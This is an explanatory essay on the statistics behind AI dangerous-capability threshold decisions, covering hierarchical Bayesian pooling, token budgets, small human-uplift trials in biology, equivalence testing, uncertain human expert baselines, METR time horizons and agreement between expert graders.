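A hierarchical model estimates success rates for tasks, subjects and whole tests together, so results on one task inform the estimates for similar ones. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version, developed at AISI, for cases where evaluators can collect fewer than 20 results per test. The accompanying software works with logs from Inspect, AISI's testing framework.

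Partial pooling moves the estimated success rate for one task toward the model's average on similar tasks, which keeps evaluators from overreacting to a few lucky attempts. Suppose a model solves tasks of a certain type about 20% of the time, and the analysis gives this average the same weight as ten attempts. If the model then succeeds on 3 of 5 attempts at a new task of this type, the estimate for that task is 5 successes out of 15, or 33%, instead of 60%. With 30 successes in 50 attempts, the estimate would be 53%. Pooling can also hide a task on which the model's success rate truly differs from the average, so if the new task is the one that matters for building a weapon, evaluators should report its unpooled result too.

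A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that a success rate exceeds a cut-off, which is more informative than reporting only whether the score did. Luettgau and colleagues note that few people would consider a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts would imply a 71% probability that its true rate is above 25%, and 6 in 10 would imply 99%. If a 25% success rate counts as crossing the threshold, a developer can compare these probabilities with the minimum probability for action implied by its loss ratio.

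They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky for threshold decisions. A very small test produces a wide interval that can contain almost any other model's, so a barely tested new model could appear equivalent to an older, safer one. Evaluators should instead state in advance how large a difference would matter, and declare two models equivalent only if the interval for the difference excludes differences that large.

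Luettgau and colleagues applied their method to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the AI models either always succeeded or always failed. The ordinary binomial model does not fit this pattern well, so the researchers used a beta-binomial model, which allows each task its own success rate. More repeats on such a test would add little information. On 33 of the 107 problems in ORAgentBench, however, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so evaluators can't assume that every test shows the same pattern.

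*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends replacing pass@*k* with a Bayesian average and an interval, and reports that this ranks models more reliably from fewer attempts. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but a decision about a capability threshold may concern an attacker who can retry, and an average success rate doesn't directly measure what that attacker could achieve.

### Fixing attempts and computing budgets in advance

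If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its developer could truthfully report that it completed the task, that it usually failed, or that it was unreliable. Choosing the score and the value of *k* before testing prevents the developer from picking the most convenient description. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, recommends running each test several times and setting a success-rate cut-off in advance, such as 10%. The model's capability level is then the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how many attempts an attacker could make.

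The computing budget for each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens a model may use adds about the same number of percentage points to its success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated networks and reports no plateau in performance as tokens increased. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so its 3 completions in 10 attempts may understate what it could do with more.

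According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, larger budgets help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, and little where feedback is missing or delayed. On one set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

An attacker can also divide a fixed token budget in different ways. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with 10 million tokens and gains 6 percentage points from each doubling. One attempt with 100 million tokens would succeed about 30% of the time. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would give a 65% chance of at least one success if they were independent and the attacker could recognise success. If the model always gets stuck at the same step, the single long attempt could be better. Evaluators should test both arrangements when the attacker they have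 in mind could use either.

AISI caps its measurements of long-term trends at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old and new models, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A low, constant cap is reasonable for measuring progress, but clearing a model requires a budget closer to what a serious attacker could spend. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's view that risk estimates should always be read alongside the budget used.

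Large token budgets make each run more expensive, so the most relevant results often come from the fewest runs. For three of the older models on The Last Ones, AISI averaged results over 15 runs for budgets up to 10 million tokens, but over only 5 runs for budgets up to 100 million. None of those models completed the attack, but five failures in five runs are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

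## Reading small trials of human uplift

Thresholds such as CB-1 concern what people achieve with a model's help, so the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, in which researchers give some participants a model and the rest ordinary tools. Evaluators can run a model hundreds of times in a day, but they can't do that with people, and many of these trials have only a few dozen participants. When a trial is that small and most participants fail at the task, the result is easy to misread.

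### How a trial works

Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. Participants attempt a stand-in task, such as producing a harmless virus or writing a plan that graders mark. The researchers choose the main outcome measure before they see any results, and preferably register it publicly.

The comparison group normally has internet access, so that the trial measures risk as improvement over existing resources. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early trial from 2024 with 100 participants, adopted this as a design principle, and Anthropic gives the same reason for its own trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing the model alone to show whether participants are getting the most out of it.

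Keeping the comparison group away from AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use chatbots at home. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly used the model and benefited as much as the group given access, a true gain of 20 percentage points would be measured as 15.

Models can also make people worse at a task, for instance by giving confident but wrong advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

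### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and could retry as often as they liked.

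An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the study, the researchers lowered one pass mark because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one. They made this change before learning who was in which group.

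Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. If the models had no effect, the model group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

### Differences and ratios

Researchers can summarise these results in two ways. The risk difference is one success rate minus the other, here −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 7. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, here 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. ("Risk" is the medical term for the probability of an outcome, even a success.)

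A ratio becomes unstable when few people in the comparison group succeed, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. The table shows what would have happened if three more or three fewer of the 76 people without models had succeeded:

| Successes without models | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 76 | +2.6 points | 1.97 |
| 5 of 76 (actual result) | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
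| 8 of 76 | −5.3 points | 0.49 |

Different results for just three people would have turned an apparent hindrance into an apparent doubling of the success rate. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds and someone in the model group does, the ratio of success rates is infinite. Chance alone can produce an infinite ratio in a small trial, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat one as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability, which deserves the closest scrutiny. With ten people per group and a true success rate of 6.6% in both, the comparison group would have no successes and the model group at least one about 25% of the time.

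Vaccaro and colleagues still prefer the ratio as the main measure, because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. But the number of additional successful attacks depends on the difference between the two success rates. A model that doubles a success rate of 0.1% adds one success per 1,000 attempts, while one that raises a 30% rate to 36% adds 60. Trials should therefore report both measures, along with the raw counts.

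### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* correctly reported that the models in this trial provided no significant uplift, but the trial was too small to show that they provided no uplift at all. With five successes in the comparison group, the model group would have needed 13 to reach significance. If the models had doubled the true success rate, the model group would have had about ten successes on average, and the trial would probably still have found no significant uplift.

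The result is still some evidence against a large effect. If the models doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Given nine successes in total, the observed split of four and five is about 0.42 times as likely if the models had this effect as it is if they had none. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of the doubling at about 30%.

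The threshold also affects how reassuring the trial is. The invented threshold used earlier required a gain of 20 percentage points. This trial's interval ends at about 7 points, so it excludes a gain that large for these participants and models, though it does not exclude a doubling.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants needed depends on the success rate without the model and on the smallest effect that matters. The figures below assume a rate of 6.6% without the model and a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate:

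| True effect of the model | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the success rate | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| 2 times | 320 | 530 |
| 3 times | 100 | 170 |
| 5 times | 35 | 57 |

Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had. With Fisher's exact test, which they used because successes were so rare, it would take about 350 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that matters. A trial designed to detect an effect that large can be small, but it would probably miss a doubling.

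Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, so they needed about 75 people per group. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. From the observed success rate without models, the researchers calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

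An easier task would have reduced the number of participants needed. If 30% of people succeeded without the model, about 42 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate with 80% power. But an easier task may also be less representative of the danger that the threshold describes.

### Anthropic's trial of weapon planning

Anthropic ran a much smaller and faster trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, so the scores also depend on how consistent the graders were.

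The group without a model scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift ratio of 2.53, and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, a ratio of 1.70. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and considered a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of 80 percentage points, a significant additional risk.

Anthropic does not define the "±" where it reports these scores, and the uncertainty in the ratios depends heavily on what it means. These are approximate 95% intervals, assuming nine people per group:

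| What "±" might mean | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 8.3 | 0.5 to 5.8 |

Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift as significant for Opus 4 and not significant for Sonnet 4, which fits the middle row best.

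On every reading, the interval for Opus 4 includes the cut-off of 2.8, so the trial could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic seems right to have treated the result of 2.53 as too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, even though it is lower. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold, but the trial alone supports that judgment only on the first reading.

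The interval for Opus 4 excludes the upper cut-off of 5 on two of the three readings, but this offers little reassurance because the ratio could hardly have reached 5. No plan can score above 100%, so if the comparison group averages 25%, the ratio cannot exceed 4. A ratio of 5 is possible only if the comparison group averages 20% or less.

The scores also measure the danger only indirectly. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic calls such written exercises much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, and says it kept a similar cut-off to be cautious. Revising the rubric can change the result as much as changing the model. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

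Anthropic ran a related virology trial for Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on that model's system card, average scores ranged from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. The ratio is again about 2.5, and it could not have exceeded 3.7 with a comparison score of 0.27. The models differed more clearly in critical errors, which averaged 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6.

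### Showing that uplift is small

An ordinary significance test can't show that a model's uplift is below a stated amount. To show this, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, which treats the effect as large enough to matter unless the data rule this out.

The usual way to show that an effect is small enough to be harmless is to run two one-sided tests (TOST). Researchers first choose the largest effect they would consider harmless in each direction. They then test whether the true effect is below the upper limit and whether it is above the lower one. If each test has a 5% error rate, both succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. For a capability threshold, only the upper limit matters, because an effect that hinders attackers is not a safety concern.

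In the laboratory trial, the 90% interval for the risk ratio ends at about 2.2, so the trial excludes a tripling but narrowly fails to exclude a doubling. Researchers would need roughly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling if the models make no difference. They also need to choose the ratio they aim to exclude before seeing the data, because a developer that chose 2.5 after seeing this interval could report that it had shown equivalence.

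### Partial progress

A trial in which nearly everyone fails the final task can still provide evidence about the earlier steps. Hong and colleagues split four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. A statistical model of how far each person got gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

These results suggest that the models gave some real help, but the evidence is weaker than "21 out of 22" implies. The 22 comparisons are far from independent, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches the fifth must have passed the fourth. Getting further also didn't always mean finishing more often. On the DNA assembly task, people with models were ahead until the last step but did no better at completing it.

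The strongest result for a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference was just short of significant. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But attendance came after random assignment, so if the models affected who kept attending, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would appear significant about 19% of the time.

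*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and formal tests and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not currently need one unambiguous answer. Detailed observation is useful for explaining a result. But a developer making a threshold determination has to choose between two verdicts, and it can't weigh the two possible errors without some estimate of how large the uplift might be.

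### Pooling tasks and trials

Researchers can also get more information from a small trial by analyzing its tasks together. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its prior are reasonable, the true ratio lies in that range with 95% probability.

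The interval implies roughly a 13% chance that the models at least doubled success on a typical task, if the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A developer whose threshold was a doubling would apply safeguards at a loss ratio of 10 but not at 5. The researchers chose this analysis after the main result, so it deserves more caution than a planned one.

Combining separate trials would narrow the interval further. Four trials identical to this one, each with four successes against five, would together give an interval for the risk ratio of about 0.4 to 1.5, which excludes a doubling. Combining trials works only if they measure roughly the same thing, and so far they don't. The ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, which range from 0.94 to 2.5, come from different tasks, models and scoring methods.

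*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured uplift depends on the task. In this study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's. The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial, since ten participants alternated between having and not having models in a fixed order, and a few found some of the test questions online. But these flaws seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Averaging the two results would give a figure that is wrong for both kinds of work.

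### Results about older models

Trials take so long that newer models have usually replaced the ones tested by the time the results are published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The delay seems to matter here. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. A 2026 model recommended the right ones. This weakens the explanation that the null result arose mainly because novices lacked hands-on skill that no chatbot could teach. Novices might still fail with the newer model, because they would have to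 carry out its advice correctly. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the trial with 2025 models for its randomised evidence on laboratory work.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how the two are related, predict each new model's uplift, and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looked worrying. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to base the estimate on, since only five of the nine evaluations they list published a ratio.

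### Whether the trials are worth running

The main argument for uplift trials is that cheaper tests can mislead in either direction. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that AI systems quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests, so those tests provide little evidence about whether a novice could use what the model knows. Trials can also show how, and how well, people use models, which benchmarks can't. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, heavier users did no better at growing cells, and participants with and without models both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them.

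Trials of human uplift are slow and expensive. The 153 laboratory participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 23,000 paid hours in total. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would take about 95,000 hours, and no developer could repeat that for every release. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running any uplift trial. Participants may also be poor stand-ins for attackers, because novices with four hours of training in using models might achieve less than someone who had practised for months.

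Large laboratory trials therefore seem most useful as occasional checks on cheaper tests, with small planning trials between the large ones to detect large changes. The delay also affects positive and negative results differently. If a trial shows that last year's model gave dangerous help, this year's more capable model can probably give it too, unless its developer has removed the ability. If the trial finds no such help, the result applies at most to last year's model, and a developer needs a further argument to extend it to a new one.

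## How uncertain human baselines move the threshold

Uplift trials are too slow to repeat for every release, so developers more often test a model alone and compare its score with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of human experts. The baseline comes from a limited sample of people working under particular conditions, so a cut-off set at "expert level" has its own random error and bias.

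### Comparing two estimates

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) contains questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the test's expert average of 22.1%. TIME reported that the experts were PhD-level virologists answering questions in their declared areas of expertise, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

The virologists' scores varied widely around the average. On questions matched to their specialties, o3 outperformed 94% of them. If their scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation was roughly 14 points, and about a third of them scored below 8% or above 36%.

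To compare a model with such a group, evaluators have to combine the error in the model's score with the error in the experts' average:

> standard error of the difference = √(model's standard error² + experts' standard deviation² ÷ number of experts)

Suppose a model scores 13% on 100 questions, and the experts average 22% with a standard deviation of 14 points. The model is 9 points behind, but the interval around that gap depends on how many experts took part:

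| Expert average based on | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the model's score minus the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as exact | 3.4 points | −16 to −2 |
| 40 experts | 4.0 points | −17 to −1 |
| 10 experts | 5.6 points | −20 to 2 |
| 5 experts | 7.1 points | −23 to 5 |

An evaluator who treats 22% as exact would conclude that the model is below expert level. With ten experts, the same scores can't support that conclusion at the same confidence level. The interval in the last row is still too narrow, because five people give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Allowing for that widens the interval to about −26 to 8.

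With ten experts, testing the model on more questions can reduce the standard error, but never below 4.4 points.

For the strongest models, the number of virologists in the baseline no longer matters much. Mythos 5 scored 56%, 34 points above the experts. Even with five experts and 100 questions, that gap would be more than four standard errors. The number of experts does matter for models near the baseline. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes its model as roughly on par with the experts, based on 101 text-only questions. A score of about 21% on that many questions has a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 29%, even before accounting for error in the baseline.

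### What the expert average measures

Each virologist answered only questions in their own specialty, but a model has to answer the whole test, so a model that scores 22% matches a panel of specialists. If the concern is that a model could replace one specialist, evaluators should compare the two on that specialist's questions.

The scoring rule also affects how large the gap between a model and experts looks. In the multiple-response format that Zhang and colleagues describe for biology benchmarks, each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking out all the true ones. Someone with a 78% chance of judging each of six statements correctly would get about 22% of questions fully right, if the judgments were independent. Raising that chance to 87% would nearly double the score, to 43%. A model that scores twice as high as experts may therefore have a much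 smaller advantage in knowledge.

The human baseline differs between versions of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a human average of 40% on the 350 unpublished virology questions it used, which came from SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the original test. A model that scored 30% on both sets would be above the human baseline on the first and below it on the second.

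### Recruiting experts and getting their best work

Like a model's score, a human baseline can be too low because the people running the test failed to draw out full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many experts took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and paid, how long they had, and which tools they could use. It warns that poorly motivated participants may make a model look more dangerous than it is. A baseline that is too high is more worrying. If a developer recruits unusually strong experts, a model can score below them and still match the ordinary specialist whose skills were the barrier to harm.

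The test conditions determine what kind of expert performance the baseline represents. Zhang and colleagues gave experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use anything except language models and help from coworkers. Their baseline therefore measures what a specialist can do alone in at most half an hour, whereas several people might spend a week on a real laboratory problem.

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made more effort to get strong human performance. They recruited 24 experts for eight AI research tasks, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Each attempt cost an average of $9,123, including wages and computing, which helps explain why human samples are small.

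Removing participants can also move a baseline. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), researchers excluded one person from each group of five for being far more accurate than the others, reasonably, because the experiment needed people who lacked the relevant skill. One of those excluded scored 84%. If the other four in that group had averaged 50%, including that person would have raised the average to 57%. Dropouts also move a baseline if they are better or worse at the task than those who stay.

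Readers often lack the details they need to judge how uncertain a human baseline is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* concludes that samples are frequently too small, drawing partly on a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and co-authors. It also cites the review on claims that a model is "above human average" that don't make clear which humans it was compared with. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the full set of STREAM criteria. Many details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none.

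### The average, the best person or a team

OpenAI gave 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols to 19 PhD scientists. The median scientist scored 42%, while the group's consensus answers scored 54%. A model that scored 48% would therefore be above expert level if the baseline is the median, but below it if the baseline is the consensus. The median seems the right baseline if one competent person could do the harm, and the consensus if the task normally takes a team.

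Using the best person's score as the baseline creates another problem, because the top score tends to rise with the number of people tested. With an average of 22% and a standard deviation of 14 points, the best of two virologists would score about 30% on average, the best of five about 38%, and the best of twenty about 48%. o3 scored 43.8%, so it would probably beat the best of five but lose to the best of twenty.

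For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt from at least two experts as the human baseline. They estimated that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. They calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, which captures some of the luck in who attempted which task, but not a weakness that all the experts shared. If stronger experts had needed half as much computing power on every task, the estimate would fall to about 1.15 and the interval to roughly 0.6 to 2.2, so the model would no longer be clearly ahead.

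### Human working time as a baseline

METR uses human baselines to measure how hard a task is. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate it by fitting this curve to a model's results:

> probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task time ÷ time horizon)^β)

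The number *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The task time is the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, and several choices affect it.

Familiarity with the code affects baseline times most. On some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a maintainer half an hour would count as a 2.5- to 9-hour task if METR timed contractors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

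METR also ignores the time spent on failed attempts. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, the recorded time is three hours. METR (2026) explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but acknowledges that counting failures as evidence of a longer task would increase the times. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also increase them. If two people take two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Across METR's tasks, the ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

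### Estimated task times and the March 2026 revision

If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take. METR (2026) reported in January that, of the 31 tasks in its new suite that take eight hours or more, only 5 had measured human times. These long tasks largely determine the time horizons of the strongest models.

METR fits its curve to estimated task times exactly as it does to measured ones. It gives less weight to tasks that have many close relatives in the suite, but not to tasks whose length is a guess. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that 80% of single human timings were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimates at eight hours could easily take two hours, or thirty. Averaging several timings of the same task would narrow the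 range. With three timings, 80% of averages should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length.

Errors in recorded task times can bias estimates of a model's time horizon. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, so a model that completes those tasks gets credit for harder work than it did. METR expects this to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The errors also tend to make 80% horizons too short.

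METR made one correction to its published figures in March, to its curve fitting rather than its human times. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In the March analysis, METR then tested other assumptions without changing its official estimates. To study the effect of errors in task times, it added more error, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and for the strongest models METR could not rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping all task times at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

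Opus 4.6 would have crossed a hypothetical threshold of ten working hours under the official estimate but not under the adjusted one. METR's trend over several years is less sensitive to such errors, because its tasks range from about a second to more than a day and many of the errors affect all models alike. But whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the level that model has reached.

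### Carrying the error into the verdict

Evaluators can include the baseline's error in a threshold determination as follows:

1. Before testing, choose the kind of expert, the working conditions, and whether to use the average, the best person or a team.
2. Score the model on the questions the experts answered.
3. Draw experts, questions and model runs at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. Do this several thousand times.
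4. Count how often the model equals or beats the experts.
5. Compare that share with the probability cut-off, 1 / (1 + *L*).
6. Repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower baseline, to allow for biases that resampling cannot reveal.

The share from the fourth step is roughly the probability that the model has reached expert level, if every size of gap seemed equally likely beforehand. Evaluators with a more definite prior should include it. With fewer than about ten experts, resampling understates the error, so the formula with a small-sample correction is safer.

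In the earlier example of a model 9 points behind the experts, the formula without that correction gives these verdicts:

| Expert average based on | Probability that the model is at expert level | Verdict at a loss ratio of 10 | Verdict at a loss ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as exact | 0.4% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 40 experts | 1.3% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 10 experts | 5% | Not crossed | Crossed |
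| 5 experts | 10% | Crossed | Crossed |

A developer with a loss ratio of 100 would clear the model only by ignoring the error in the baseline.

Bias in the baseline can matter as much as the number of experts. Suppose the developer recruited its ten experts from elite laboratories, so their scores overstate the true average of the relevant specialists, which is 17%. The probability that the model has reached the specialists' level rises from 5% to about 24%, and even a developer with a loss ratio of 10 should apply the safeguards. If poor pay instead lowered the experts' scores and the true average is 27%, the probability falls to about 0.6%. Developers should report such a range when the decision to apply safeguards changes within it.

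### Fixed cut-offs and cut-offs tied to people

A developer could avoid recalculating the baseline by choosing a fixed score, such as 22%. The same rule then applies to every model, and nobody can change it by recruiting different experts. But if the score came from a human sample, it still contains that sample's error, so an unusually strong group of experts would leave the cut-off too high for every later model.

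Tying the cut-off to current human performance makes its meaning clearer but can make the result extremely unstable. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. A model's horizon is then the length at which it becomes less reliable than people. A related forum page is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 845,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes.

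When two curves run close together, a small shift in one can move the point where they cross very far. The forecast of when models would reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026. According to the post proposing the method, METR has given these human success rates little weight because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That caution seems justified when the aim is to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

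A fixed cut-off that allows for error in its human baseline is probably the better choice. If ten experts average 22% with a standard error of 4.4 points, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 15%. A cut-off at 15% would guard against the possibility that the experts were better than the group they represent, but it would also cause more false alarms. The developer could repeat the baseline on a schedule announced in advance, so that the cut-off stays current and nobody chooses it after seeing a new model's score.

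## When expert graders disagree

Most of the human baselines above come from tests with an answer key, but a plan for making a virus has none. An expert has to judge whether the plan would work, and an equally qualified expert may disagree. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on several such judgments. Experts mark free-form answers, assess what a model revealed in red-teaming sessions and decide whether a plan is feasible. Developers also ask their own staff whether a model could do a researcher's job.

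Anthropic used all of these methods for Claude Opus 4.6. Experts graded reports written by 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology, and more than a dozen specialists probed the model for dangerous help. A survey of 16 employees provided the main evidence that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even when the graders disagree about nearly every item that matters. Suppose two experts each judge 200 attack plans, and each marks 10 of them (5%) as workable:

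| | Second expert: workable | Second expert: unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: workable | 3 | 7 |
| First expert: unworkable | 7 | 183 |

The graders agree on 186 of the 200 plans, or 93%. But they agree on only 3 of the 17 plans that seem workable to at least one of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If both experts had picked their 10 plans at random, they would both say "workable" 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%) and both say "unworkable" 90.25% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% of plans. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond this by the most they could have achieved:

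> kappa = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Even with 200 plans, the estimate here is noisy, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.53. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with real incidents. It reports a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, and acknowledges that the agreement could be due to chance.

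Kappa depends on how common successes are as well as on the graders' skill. Suppose two graders each recognise 90% of workable plans and 90% of unworkable ones, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the plans are workable, but only 0.25 if 5% are. A low kappa on a test with few successes therefore doesn't prove that the graders were careless. Developers should publish the counts with kappa so that readers can see where the graders disagreed.

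For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

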